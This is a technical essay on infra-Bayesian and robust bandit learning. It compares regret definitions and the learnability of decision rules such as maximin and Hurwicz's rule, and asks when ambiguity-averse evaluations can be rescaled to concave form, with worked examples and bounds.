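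The agent does learn in the "trap bandit". One arm wins with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a risky world, the better-looking arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst case over whether the world is safe or risky. The Bayesian agents in the comparison below put a prior on the two possibilities and always choose the arm with the highest expected reward.

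| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage over the Bayesian agent comes entirely from the false prior, and its caution leads to high regret when worlds are mostly safe. The figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds in which each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret. If so, the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the worse arm in 99 rounds of its median run in the mostly safe setting.

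Aryal and colleagues note that their agent's regret still grows linearly. This does not conflict with the theorems, because the experiments measure regret against the best policy for someone who knows whether the world is safe or risky, a more demanding benchmark than the maximin value. The agent also lacks the optimistic exploration that the proofs rely on. The experiments show that it is possible to compute with the belief objects, but they do not test the regret bounds.

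### Where each assumption enters

The table below lists four properties and the steps of these proofs that need each one. This classification follows from the definitions and the steps described above, and does not appear in the papers.

The proof does not always need linear reward. In one of Kosoy's examples, the reward is a convex function of the outcome, so the average reward in a block is at least the reward of the average outcome, as a regret bound requires. The entries marked "convex suffices" refer to this inequality. Convexity of the credal sets matters because the adversary can change its distribution every round, and the average of its choices is guaranteed to be a possible choice only if the set is convex. The last column marks the steps that add, subtract or bound amounts of reward. These steps would be meaningless if the evaluation only ranked the options.

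| Learner | Proof step | Linear expected reward | Convex credal sets | Lipschitz-type inequality (Lemma 6) | Values in units of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Define regret as T·V* minus the total reward | No | No | No | Yes |
| Ellipsoid | Reduce an arm's worst case to its feasible mean outcomes | Yes (convex suffices) | No | No | No |
| Ellipsoid | Treat a block's average outcome as feasible, up to noise | No | Yes | No | No |
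| Ellipsoid | Limit how often the ellipsoid grows | No | No | No | No |
| Ellipsoid | Show that the highest score is at least V* minus a small error | Only through Lemma 6 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ellipsoid | Turn a block's average outcome into the reward earned | Yes (convex suffices) | No | No | Yes |
| Ellipsoid | Add up the shortfalls of all blocks | No | No | No | Yes |
| Ellipsoid | Find the best-scoring arm in polynomial time | Yes | Yes, for the provisional sets | No | Only for the rounding error |
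| E2D | Compute a forecast that keeps total wealth constant | Yes, for the pessimistic bettor | Yes | No | Yes, for the pessimistic bettor |
| E2D | Bound the total inaccuracy β | No | Yes | No | No |
| E2D | Bound the total over-optimism α | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| E2D | Combine the coefficient, α and δ into a regret bound | Yes | No | No | Yes |

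## What the learner is compared with, and which decision rules can be learned

The bounds in the previous section compare the learner's total reward with T·V*, the most anyone could guarantee over T rounds. A learner's shortfall can be defined in other ways, but for some of these definitions, comparable bounds are impossible even for maximin. The choice of definition matters even more outside the maximin class.

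### Three definitions of regret

In the robust bandit game with true hypothesis h, v_h(x) is, as before, the lowest expected reward of arm x, and V_h is the maximum of v_h(x) over all arms.

*Realised-reward regret* is the quantity in the theorems, T·V_h minus the expected total reward. It depends on what the adversary does.

*Round-by-round regret* is the sum over rounds of E[V_h − v_h(x_t)], where x_t is the arm played in round t. It uses each played arm's worst case under h, even if the adversary's actual choice was better for the learner.

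*Whole-policy regret* evaluates the learner once. Let W_h(π) be the lowest expected total reward of policy π against any adversary who respects h. The regret of π is the highest value of W_h over all policies, minus W_h(π). Kosoy also describes regret as a comparison between what an algorithm guarantees and what one could guarantee if the credal sets were known.

In a classical stochastic bandit, each arm has a single expected reward and the three definitions agree. With credal sets, realised-reward regret and whole-policy regret still agree if the adversary minimises the learner's total expected reward, because the highest value of W_h is T·V_h. A learner who always plays the best arm has an expected reward of at least V_h in every round, so W_h is at least T·V_h for that policy. Against any policy, the adversary can wait until the learner has chosen an arm and then pick the distribution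 with the lowest expected reward. The learner's expected reward in each round is then v_h(x_t), which is at most V_h, so no policy can guarantee more than T·V_h.

This proof uses two features of the game. One is that the adversary sees the arm before choosing. Suppose the arms are the red and black tickets on urn B, which has between 30 and 70 red balls. Each ticket guarantees 0.3, and tossing a coin to pick the colour doesn't help if the adversary sets the mix after seeing the result. If the adversary has to set the mix before the toss, the coin guarantees 0.5. Kosoy handles this second case by treating each randomised choice as an arm with its own credal set, which raises V_h to 0.5.

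The other feature is that the adversary chooses again in each round. If the supplier had to keep one mix for the whole game, a learner who alternated between red and black would win half the time on average, whatever the mix. The best whole-policy guarantee would then be 0.5 per round, although neither ticket guarantees more than 0.3 in a single round. Unlike a benchmark built from single rounds, whole-policy regret accounts for this kind of hedging over time.

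### Why round-by-round regret is unattainable

Suppose there are two arms and two hypotheses. Each arm pays either 0 or 1, and the hypotheses restrict the chance of a 1.

| Hypothesis | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Best guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | at least 0.5 | exactly 0.6 | 0.6 (arm 2) |
| M′ | exactly 0.8 | exactly 0.6 | 0.8 (arm 1) |

The adversary can let arm 1 pay with probability 0.8 in every round, which both hypotheses allow. The learner's data then have the same distribution under either hypothesis, so the expected number of times it plays arm 1 in T rounds, N, is also the same. Its round-by-round regret is 0.1·N under M, where arm 1 is guaranteed to pay only 0.5, and 0.2·(T − N) under M′. Lowering one raises the other, and they are equal, at T/15, when N is two thirds of T. Every policy therefore has a regret of at least T/15 under M or M′, however much data it collects. Over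 1,500 rounds, that is at least 100.

The learner in this example has made no mistake that lowers its reward. If it always plays arm 1, it earns 0.8 per round, which is as much as M′ guarantees and more than M guarantees. Round-by-round regret under M still penalises it for a risk that never occurred.

Appel and Kosoy use the forecast's predicted reward for the chosen arm in their decision-estimation coefficient. The direct analogue of the classical definition would use the arm's worst case under the hypothesis, which may be far below what the learner earns.

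The adversary could also mislead the learner by giving high rewards at first. Suppose M is true, and arm 1 gives an average reward of 0.8 for 1,000 rounds and 0.5 after that. A learner who stays with arm 1 until its average drops to 0.6 will switch after about 2,000 more rounds. By then it has received about 1,800 in 3,000 rounds, the same as arm 2 would have given, because the high early rewards offset the later losses.

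The essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* uses this idea to prove that a learner with finitely many arms can have vanishing average regret under every bandit hypothesis. The learner usually plays the arm with the best average so far, and keeps trying the others, but less and less often. In the long run, the average of the truly best arm can't stay below V_h, whatever the adversary does. Any arm that the learner prefers must have an average at least as high, and the learner abandons it if its average drops. So the total reward is at least T·V_h, up to an error that grows more slowly than T.

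### Why the maximin value is the right benchmark for rewards

One could compare realised rewards with a benchmark B_h other than V_h for each crisp hypothesis h. The learner's total reward would then have to never fall short of T·B_h by more than an amount sublinear in T.

If B_h is higher than V_h, no learner can succeed, even if it knows h. The adversary can always pick the worst distribution for the chosen arm, and the shortfall is then at least T·(B_h − V_h). For the urn B ticket, a benchmark of 0.5, halfway between its lowest and highest chances of winning, leads to a shortfall of 20 over 100 rounds if the supplier always leaves 30 red balls. If B_h is lower than V_h, the benchmark adds nothing, because any learner with sublinear regret against V_h also meets the lower one. V_h is therefore the highest benchmark a learner could hope to meet against every permitted adversary. This argument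 covers only benchmarks fixed by the hypothesis, not those that depend on how the adversary played.

The usual benchmark of the latter kind is the best fixed arm in hindsight. It is at least as demanding as the maximin value, because if hypothesis h is true, the arm that attains V_h would have had an expected reward of at least V_h in each round. Adversarial-bandit algorithms therefore also meet the maximin benchmark when there are finitely many arms. When each round is an episode of several steps, the hindsight benchmark can be far too demanding. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of robust Markov decision processes in which regret against it must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

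Kosoy and Pathak compare their maximin benchmark with others in the literature. Work on *partial monitoring*, where the learner's observations need not reveal its reward, measures regret against the best action for the true environment or the best fixed action in hindsight. The closest match to the maximin benchmark is in Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David's supervised learning framework. Each hypothesis in that framework assigns a set of permitted labels to an example, and the learner is compared with one who knows the set but not which label the adversary will pick from it.

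*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* illustrates a weakness of the maximin benchmark with learners that have low regret but behave foolishly. In the following version, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, each bad observation adds a loss of 1, and one of the learner's two actions always adds an extra 0.2. The learner takes that action for as long as good and bad observations strictly alternate, and never takes it again once the pattern breaks. If every hypothesis is a bandit, this learner has low regret. An adversary with limited control can't keep up the pattern for long, and one with full control would rather make every observation bad, for a loss of 1 per round, than keep up the pattern for an average loss of 0.7. But if the real environment happens to alternate, the learner incurs an unnecessary loss of 0.2 in every round.

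A richer set of hypotheses can rule out some of these failures. Suppose the observation is bad in exactly the rounds whose number is not divisible by any square above 1, which is about 61% of them, and a foolish learner takes the costly action as long as this pattern continues. Now add the hypothesis that observations are good in every fourth and every ninth round and the adversary chooses the rest. Under this hypothesis, the adversary can make a sensible learner lose at most 2/3 per round, but it can make the foolish learner lose about 0.81 per round by keeping up the pattern, so the foolish learner now has linear regret. Nobody knows how rich the set of hypotheses has to be for low regret to imply sensible behaviour in realistic environments.

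For evaluations outside the maximin class, whole-policy regret is the natural definition to extend. Round-by-round regret already fails for maximin. Realised-reward regret needs an adversary whose options don't depend on how the learner evaluates them, and the running example from the first section has no such adversary. Whole-policy regret only requires that a hypothesis h can assign a value to each policy. If I_h(π) is that value on a per-round scale, the regret of π is the highest value of I_h over all policies minus I_h(π). For maximin with a per-round average, this is the regret in the theorems divided by T.

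### Replacing the maximin rule

Kosoy has asked whether infra-Bayesian learners could use a different decision rule, with learnability as the test. The hypotheses are *laws*, each of which assigns to every policy a credal set of distributions over everything that could happen from the first action onwards. The decision rule D, which turns a credal set into a number, may vary while the law stays fixed.

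The definition uses a fixed window length k and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A short record consists of the k actions and observations that start at a random time step, where step n has probability (1 − γ)γⁿ. For each policy, the law gives a credal set over these records. D is any continuous function that assigns a number to such a credal set, and the optimal policy is the one with the highest number. For maximin, D is the lowest expected reward, where the reward depends on the short record. This amounts to the worst-case discounted average reward.

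A set of laws is *learnable* for D if some family of policies, one for each γ, has a shortfall in D that goes to zero under every law in the set as γ approaches 1. The shortfall is measured against the best policy for that law, so it is a form of whole-policy regret. As γ approaches 1, the learner gives more weight to the distant future and has more time to explore.

Some sets of laws are not learnable for any sensible decision rule. Suppose the learner's first action leads to either permanent bliss or permanent misery, and two hypotheses differ on which action leads to which. No learner can do well under both. Kosoy therefore considers sets of laws without such traps, for example those with finitely many states in which the learner can always get from any state to any other. The table lists the main claims, all of which Kosoy states without proof.

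| Decision rule | Kosoy's claim |
|---|---|
| Lowest expected reward (maximin) | Learnable for all finite-state laws without traps of this kind |
| Weighted average of the lowest and highest expected reward | Learnable |
| Any rule whose value never falls when the credal set grows | Seems learnable |
| Sum of the lowest expected values of two different rewards | Not learnable in general |
| Maximin plus a rule that never falls when the credal set grows | Not learnable in general |

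The idea behind the third row is that if extra possibilities never hurt, the learner can treat the adversary as a collaborator. Kosoy doesn't consider these rules very interesting.

Several of the other claims can be checked in the bandit setting. The arguments in the rest of this subsection follow from the definitions and are not Kosoy's.

Economists call the weighted average of the worst and best cases *Hurwicz's rule*. Suppose the weights are equal, arm 1 may have any mean reward from 0 to 1, and arm 2 has a mean of exactly 0.6. Always playing arm 1 is worth 0.5, and always playing arm 2 is worth 0.6. A policy that starts with arm 1 and switches to arm 2 if arm 1 turns out to be worse is worth about 0.8, because its average reward is close to 0.6 at worst and 1 at best.

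This also works when the learner doesn't know the hypothesis. Suppose again that the learner usually plays the arm with the best average so far. In the worst case, its average reward approaches the highest guarantee of any arm. In the best case, the adversary always picks the distribution with the highest mean, which turns the game into a classical bandit, and the learner's average approaches the highest mean that any arm can have. No policy can beat either average, so no policy can beat a weighted average of the two. If the number of arms is finite, the learner therefore has vanishing regret under Hurwicz's rule, whatever the weights.

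A sum of two worst cases is different because different actions may be best for the two rewards. Suppose arm a gives one unit of reward r₁ when it works, arm b gives one unit of r₂ when it works, and neither gives anything else. Under hypothesis h, arm a always works and the adversary decides whether arm b works. Under h′, arm b always works and the adversary decides whether arm a works. The rule adds the lowest expected average of r₁ to the lowest expected average of r₂.

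Always playing arm a is worth 1 under h, and always playing arm b is worth 1 under h′. Suppose both arms always work, which both hypotheses allow, and let α be the average share of rounds in which the learner plays arm a. Under h, the lowest average of r₁ is at most α, since it equals α when both arms always work, and the lowest average of r₂ is 0, since another adversary could switch off arm b. So the policy is worth at most α under h and, by the same reasoning, at most 1 − α under h′. The two regrets add up to at least 1, so one of them is at least 1/2 however long the game lasts.

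The rule evaluates the policy against two different adversaries and adds the results, although the learner faces only one of them. If the rule instead took the worst case of r₁ + r₂, the difficulty would disappear, because both arms give a total reward of 1 when they work.

A similar example confirms the last row of the table. Let the rule be the lowest average of r₁ plus the highest average of r₂. Arm a always gives 1/2 in r₁ and 0 in r₂. Arm b always gives 1 in r₂. In r₁, arm b gives 0 under h′, while under h the adversary chooses whether it gives 0 or 1/2.

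The best policy under h′ is to play arm b, which is worth 1. Under h, a policy that tries arm b and switches to arm a if the r₁ payments stop is worth about 3/2, since it secures nearly 1/2 in r₁ and may get 1 in r₂. But if arm b pays nothing in r₁, the learner can't tell h from h′. If it plays arm b in a share β of rounds in that case, its regret is (1 − β)/2 under h′ and about β/2 or more under h, so at least one of the two regrets is about 1/4 or more.

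Kosoy leaves open whether any rules are learnable besides Hurwicz's rule (which includes maximin) and rules whose value never falls when the credal set grows. Rules that differ only by a continuous, strictly increasing change of scale count as the same here, since such a change doesn't affect learnability. Any other learnable rules would generalise infra-Bayesianism. If there are none, learnability would be a new argument for maximin, since the axiomatic foundations of decision theory have not used learnability. There appears to be no later published answer.

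Another rule also seems learnable, at least for bandits. It takes the lower of r₁'s worst case and r₂'s worst case instead of adding them. Suppose there are finitely many hypotheses, and let c_h be the highest level at which a learner who knew h could keep both average rewards in the long run. A learner who doesn't know h can adopt the remaining hypothesis with the highest c_h and repeatedly play a policy that, under that hypothesis, guarantees nearly that level over a long block of rounds. It drops the hypothesis if either total reward falls further behind that level than chance would explain. The learner is very unlikely to drop the true hypothesis, and while the true hypothesis remains, the adopted one has a c_h at least as high. Both totals stay close to the adopted level until the learner drops the hypothesis, and it loses only a sublinear amount of reward for each hypothesis it drops.

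This extends maximin only modestly. A maximin learner would do the same if the adversary could also secretly choose, before play, which of the two rewards counts. The argument also doesn't cover laws with states, which Kosoy's question includes.

These results don't answer the question for the economists' wider class either, because Kosoy's D is the same for all laws and depends only on the credal set, while in the wider class the attitude to ambiguity may vary from one hypothesis to another.

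### Reducing Hurwicz's rule to maximin

Kosoy has also pointed out that one can replace Hurwicz's rule by maximin with a different credal set. Let Θ be the original credal set and let w be the weight on the worst case. Hurwicz's rule gives action a the value

H(a) = w·(lowest expected utility of a over Θ) + (1 − w)·(highest expected utility of a over Θ).

Let a* be an action with the highest value of H, and let μ* be the distribution in Θ under which a* does best. Replacing each distribution μ in Θ with the mixture wμ + (1 − w)μ* gives a smaller credal set, Θ_w.

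The maximin value of any action a over Θ_w is w times its lowest expected utility over Θ, plus 1 − w times its expected utility under μ*. The second term can't exceed the corresponding term in H(a), so the maximin value is at most H(a). The two are equal for a*, by the choice of μ*. Since a* maximizes H, it is a maximin choice for Θ_w. Any other maximin choice has the same maximin value, H(a*), so its value of H is at least H(a*). Every maximin choice for Θ_w is therefore optimal under Hurwicz's rule for Θ.

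For urn B with equal weights, both tickets have a Hurwicz value of 0.5. If a* is the red ticket, μ* gives red a probability of 0.7, and the probabilities of red in Θ_w range from 0.5 to 0.7. Under maximin, the red ticket keeps its value of 0.5, but the black ticket's value drops to 0.3. The reduction preserves one optimal choice but may lose equally good ones.

Constructing Θ_w also requires knowing the best action under Hurwicz's rule, so the reduction doesn't make the choice any easier. Kosoy is interested in how it affects a learner's prior. If the prior favours simple hypotheses, the reduced hypotheses are still simple, provided the utility function is simple and w is not too small. At w = 0, the credal set shrinks to a single distribution, and the learner is an ordinary Bayesian.

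In a repeated game, the actions in this argument are whole policies. Mixing with μ* then means tossing one coin before play to decide whether the adversary is hostile or generous for the entire game. In the earlier example with the uncertain arm and the 0.6 arm, the policy that switches gets about 0.6 against the hostile adversary and 1 against the generous one, which again averages 0.8. But the adversary's options now depend on a coin toss that the learner never sees, so this is no longer a robust bandit, and the √T bounds from the previous section don't apply directly.

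Something similar is possible for the running example. At each level t, it applies maximin to the state-1 probabilities from (1 − t)/2 to (1 + t)/2. If t is the value of the best available profile, that profile has a lowest expected payoff of at least t over this interval, and every profile with a lower value has a lowest expected payoff below t. Maximin over this interval therefore leads to the same choice as the original evaluation. With (1/2, 1/2) and (1, 0) on offer, the best value is 0.5, the interval runs from 0.25 to 0.75, and the two profiles have maximin values of 0.5 and 0.25. Here too, finding the credal set requires knowing the best value, which a learner who is unsure of the hypothesis may not know.

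## Choosing a scale for an evaluation that only ranks options

Whole-policy regret is the value of the best policy minus the value of the learner's policy, and preferences alone don't determine that difference. If g is strictly increasing, I and g(I) rank all options the same way, so they describe the same agent but give it different regrets. Suppose that under one hypothesis the best policy is worth 0.9 and the learner's is worth 0.7, and that under a second hypothesis they are worth 0.3 and 0.2.

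| Scale | Regret under the first hypothesis | Regret under the second hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Cube of I | 0.386 | 0.019 |
| Cube root of I | 0.078 | 0.085 |

On the cube-root scale, the second hypothesis has the larger regret. A learner that tries to keep its largest regret small would therefore guard against different hypotheses depending on the scale, even though its preferences stay the same. Unless there is a reason to choose one scale over the others, a regret bound for such a learner partly reflects an arbitrary choice of g.

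### Certainty equivalents

The economists' axioms single out a scale. The important axiom is *Risk Independence*, which concerns only acts that give the same consequence in every state. If consequence x is at least as good as y, then mixing each with a third consequence z, in the same proportions, preserves the order. Cerreia-Vioglio explains that Risk Independence, completeness, transitivity, monotonicity and continuity together imply that there is a utility function u whose expected value ranks these constant acts. This function is *cardinally unique*, which means that the only other functions whose expected values give the same ranking are au + b, with a > 0.

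Certainty equivalents extend this scale to acts whose consequences depend on the state. A *certainty equivalent* of an act is a sure consequence that is exactly as good as the act. Every act with finitely many possible consequences has one. By monotonicity, the act is at least as good as getting its worst consequence for sure and no better than getting its best consequence for sure. Mixtures of these two consequences range continuously from the worst to the best. Some are at least as good as the act, others are at most as good, and by completeness every mixture belongs to at least one of these groups. Continuity makes both groups closed, so they must overlap, and any mixture in the overlap is a certainty equivalent. A normalised evaluation assigns the act the utility of its certainty equivalent.

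For the urn bets, this value comes from a comparison with a transparent urn of 100 balls, k of them red. If winning has utility 1 and losing utility 0, a bet on red from the transparent urn is worth k/100. A ticket on the opaque urn B is worth the k/100 at which the bettor is indifferent between the two bets. For the maximin bettor who knows only that urn B has between 30 and 70 red balls, k is 30. A regret of 0.1 is then a loss of ten red balls from a transparent urn. Risk Independence implies that a difference of ten balls matters equally everywhere on the scale. For instance, a coin toss between urns with 20 and 80 red balls is as good as a coin toss between urns with 30 and 70.

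Changing u to au + b multiplies every regret by a, which affects neither comparisons nor rates as long as all hypotheses share the same u. Requiring a shared u is reasonable because a hypothesis about the urn shouldn't change how much the bettor likes winning. The attitude to ambiguity may still differ between hypotheses.

The scale doesn't require uncertainty aversion. It also doesn't require arbitrarily good or bad consequences, which would conflict with the bounded rewards in the regret theorems. All monotone and continuous preferences that satisfy Risk Independence, the class studied in *Absolute and Relative Ambiguity Aversion* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2017), have a scale of this kind.

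An agent that violates Risk Independence can still have certainty equivalents, but their units are a matter of convention. One could measure them in red balls or money, but ten more balls might matter much more to the agent near 100 than near 50, and its choices would no longer determine a utility function whose expected value ranks the transparent urns. Without continuity, certainty equivalents may not exist at all. For example, a bettor might compare the worst payoffs first and look at the best payoffs only to break ties. This bettor prefers a ticket with profile (1, 0) to a sure 0, because it ties on the worst payoff and wins on the best, but prefers any sure payoff above 0 to the ticket, so no sure payoff is as good as the ticket without being better.

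### Rescaling to restore concavity

For agents who satisfy the axioms, the certainty equivalent is a scale that isn't arbitrary, but it need not be concave, as the running example from the first section shows. One might still try to find another scale on which an evaluation is concave, prove a regret bound there and translate the bound back into utility units.

This works for smooth ambiguity preferences, the class that includes the square-root bettor from the first section. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, derive them from three axioms about choices. Their decision maker has several candidate probability distributions in mind, like a manager whose experts disagree about a venture's chance of success. The first axiom says that the decision maker ranks lotteries with known odds by expected utility, using a function u. The second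 says the same about bets on which candidate distribution is right, but with a utility function that may differ from u. Choices among these bets reveal the weight μ(p) the decision maker gives each candidate p. The third axiom connects the two kinds of choice by treating an act as a bet that pays the act's certainty equivalent under p if p is right.

The function v in the smooth formula expresses the second utility function in terms of the first. It is concave if the decision maker is more cautious about bets on which distribution is right than about lotteries with known odds. Klibanoff and colleagues define ambiguity aversion as a dislike of spreading out the possible expected utilities around the same average, which is equivalent to v being concave. A linear v gives ordinary expected utility. If v is exponential, −e^(−αt)/α, the aversion stays constant when all payoffs rise by the same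 amount, which makes the certainty equivalent translation invariant.

Suppose the red ticket on urn B has an expected utility of 0.3 or 0.7, with equal weights. With an exponential v, it is worth about 0.48 for α = 1, 0.37 for α = 10 and 0.31 for α = 100. As α grows, the value approaches the maximin value of 0.3, so Klibanoff and colleagues describe maximin as the limit of infinite ambiguity aversion. They consider it an advantage over maximin that their model separates information (μ) from taste (v). If a maximin agent's credal set grows, the agent may have become less informed or more cautious, and the maximin model doesn't distinguish the two. With the separation, a learner's hypotheses can differ in their candidates and weights but share one v, so a single rescaling works for all of them.

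That rescaling is v itself. If φ is a payoff profile and I(φ) its certainty equivalent, then

v(I(φ)) = Σ μ(p)·v(E_p[φ]),

with the sum running over the candidates. Each expected payoff E_p[φ] is linear in φ, so v(E_p[φ]) is concave in φ, and an average of concave functions is concave.

Whether v(I) is also an infradistribution depends on how v behaves at zero. Monotonicity and concavity already hold. If v(0) is finite, we can shift v and rescale it by a positive factor so that sure payoffs of 0 and 1 get the required values. The remaining condition, uniform continuity, holds if v is continuous on [0, 1]. The square root and the rescaled exponential qualify, but the logarithm doesn't, because it goes to minus infinity at zero. The square root lacks the finite Lipschitz constant that many infra-Bayesian proofs rely on, because its slope at zero is infinite. The rescaled exponential has a Lipschitz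 constant of α/(1 − e^(−α)), or about 1.58 for α = 1.

Converting a regret bound back to utility units usually loosens it by at most a constant factor. A concave v is flattest at 1, so a difference of r between two values of v(I) corresponds to a difference of at most r/v′(1) in I, where v′(1) is the slope at 1. For the square root, this at most doubles the regret. The bound can loosen by more than a constant factor only if v becomes completely flat at 1.

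A smooth decision maker thus has two scales based on behaviour, u for known odds and v for bets on the right distribution. A later paper, *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, strengthens the case for v. It gives conditions under which choices among ordinary acts uniquely determine v and the weights, provided that the decision maker believes data could eventually reveal the true distribution. But the two scales give different regrets, and rewards in a repeated game are in units of u.

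### When the certainty equivalent is itself concave

Some smooth preferences need no rescaling. If v is smooth, with positive slope and negative curvature, the certainty equivalent is concave for every choice of weights and candidates exactly when τ(t) = −v′(t)/v″(t) is concave. Economists call τ *risk tolerance* when t is wealth. The condition goes back to Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya's book *Inequalities*. Hennessy and Lapan (2006), in *On the Nature of Certainty Equivalent Functionals*, state that the certainty equivalent of risky wealth is concave if risk tolerance is concave in wealth. The same mathematics applies here with expected utilities in place of wealth.

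An approximation explains why τ must be concave. If the expected utility is m + z or m − z with equal weights, and z is small, the certainty equivalent is about m − z²/(2τ(m)). This is concave if the subtracted term is jointly convex in m and z, which is true exactly when τ is concave. The square root has τ(t) = 2t, the logarithm has τ(t) = t and the exponential has a constant τ of 1/α. All three satisfy the condition because linear functions are concave.

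A v with a sharp bend can fail. Suppose v(t) is 2t for t ≤ 1/2 and t + 1/2 for t > 1/2, and two candidate distributions have equal weight. The next table gives the expected utilities of three options under each candidate.

| Expected utilities | Average of v | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 0.25 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 and 1 | 1.25 | 0.750 |

The middle option is a half-and-half mixture of the other two, but its certainty equivalent of 0.5 is below their average of about 0.56, so this bettor's evaluation, though quasiconcave, is not concave in utility units. A change of scale makes it concave. The values in the middle column are evenly spaced, as the general argument for v(I) allows. Rounding off the bend to make v smooth doesn't help, because τ would then be small near the bend and large on either side of it.

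### An evaluation that no rescaling can make concave

For the running example, (x + y)/(2 + |x − y|), no change of scale works. Where x is at least y, the profiles worth t are those with

(1 − t)x + (1 + t)y = 2t.

This is a straight line whose slope depends on t. If extended beyond the square of possible payoffs, these lines all meet at the point (−1, 1). The lines spread apart as they move away from that point, so the value changes more slowly farther from it.

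The profiles (1/2, 1/4) and (3/4, 1/8), for instance, both lie on the line for t = 1/3. A small increase δ in the second payoff raises the value by about 0.593δ at the first profile and about 0.508δ at the second. Any rescaling g multiplies both numbers by the slope of g at 1/3, so their ratio remains 7 to 6.

A concave function doesn't allow this. If g(I) were concave, the tangent plane to its graph at the first profile would lie on or above the graph everywhere. Along the line for t = 1/3, g(I) is constant, so the plane is level in that direction and touches the graph at the second profile too. It is then also the tangent plane there, so the two slopes must be equal. Since their ratio is 7 to 6, they can be equal only if both are zero, so the slope of g at 1/3 must be zero.

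The same reasoning applies at every level where g is differentiable. An increasing function is differentiable almost everywhere, so g would have derivative zero almost everywhere. A sure payoff of k has value k, so g(I) equals g on the sure payoffs, and g would have to be concave because g(I) is. But a concave function whose derivative is zero almost everywhere is constant, and g is strictly increasing, so no such g exists.

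Reny (2013), in *A simple proof of the nonconcavifiability of functions*, proves a general theorem that covers this case. Suppose a function is continuous along line segments and each of its contour sets (the sets on which it has a constant value) is convex. Then no strictly increasing transformation can make it concave unless all the contour sets are parallel. The running example meets the conditions on the triangle where x is at least y, and its contour lines there are not parallel. Reny credits the intuition to a 1975 paper by Robert Aumann.

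Connell and Rasmusen (2017), in *Concavifying the Quasiconcave*, trace the problem to early work on quasiconcavity by Bruno de Finetti and Werner Fenchel. Both asked whether every quasiconcave function is a rescaled concave one. Fenchel's counterexample, y + √(x + y²), increases in both variables when x is positive, and its contour lines are also straight but not parallel. Yakar Kannai later worked out conditions under which a concave utility function can represent convex preferences. Connell and Rasmusen give a complete answer for continuous functions and strict concavity.

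Preferences with smooth, strictly curved contours can also lack a concave representation. *A Pedagogical Example of Non-concavifiable Preferences* (Schummer, 1998) informally describes such a case. Along one line of options, the best point b lies between two points a and c. A point that is a fraction q of the way from c to b is as good as the point a fraction q² of the way from a to b. Suppose some scale makes the values concave along the line. Their slope at a is then finite, because a lies in the line's interior. On c's side, the values therefore start with a slope of zero, because q² barely changes near q = 0. A concave function that starts out flat can't rise, so it can't reach the higher value at b. Some scale always works for either side of the peak alone, but both sides must use the same scale. In three dimensions, *A note on quasi-convex functions* (Krylov, 2017) constructs a smooth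 quasiconvex function that no smooth, strictly monotone rescaling makes convex or concave near any point, so restricting the options to a small region doesn't help in general.

Connell and Rasmusen stress that almost any sufficiently regular, strictly quasiconcave function can be made concave by rescaling. Bending the contours of the running example slightly might therefore make such a rescaling possible, but g would have to flatten out sharply as the value rises. Their condition for twice-differentiable functions compares how fast the slope changes along a contour with how strongly the contour curves. The nearer the contours are to straight lines, the more sharply g has to flatten.

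A concave scale can exist and still give regret bounds too loose to be useful. Suppose, for example, that the slope of g has to fall at a proportional rate of at least 10 per unit of value. The least severe choice is an exponential, with slope proportional to e^(−10t). If t and g both run from 0 to 1, the slope at the top is about 0.00045, so translating a regret bound back to utility units can multiply it by about 2,200. Halving the curvature of the contours roughly doubles the required rate and raises the factor to about 24 million.

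### How rescaling changes the rate

The following bounds come directly from the definitions rather than from the literature. They use the *modulus of continuity* of g, written ω(r), which is the most that g can change between two values that differ by at most r. Let R_T be T times the whole-policy regret on the original per-round scale. The average regret is R_T/T, so on the new scale it is at most ω(R_T/T), and the total is at most

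T·ω(R_T/T).

If one instead adds up a separate regret for each round, the same bound holds as long as ω is concave. The sum of ω(r_t) over all rounds is then at most T times ω of the average r_t. (If ω isn't concave, one can replace it by the smallest concave function above it.)

If g is Lipschitz with constant L, then ω(r) is at most L·r, and regret of order √T remains of order √T. If g is the square root, then ω(r) = √r, and regret of order √T becomes order T^(3/4). The function g(t) = 2/(2 + ln(1/t)), with g(0) = 0, is continuous, increasing and concave from 0 to 1, but near zero it rises faster than any positive power of t. It turns √T into 4T/(4 + ln T), which is of order T/log T.

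| Rescaling | Bound on total regret | Average per round, T = 10⁶ | Average per round, T = 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | √T | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Square root | T^(3/4) | 0.032 | 0.001 |
| 2/(2 + ln(1/t)) | 4T/(4 + ln T) | 0.225 | 0.126 |

With the logarithmic rescaling, a million times as many rounds don't even halve the bound on average regret.

These are upper bounds, and the regret on a particular problem may be lower. For example, under one fixed hypothesis whose best value is 0.25, the square root has a slope of 1 near that value, so in the long run it hardly changes the regret. The slower rates matter for guarantees that hold uniformly over a class of hypotheses, such as the robust-bandit bounds, because some hypotheses may have best values close to a point where the transformation is steep.

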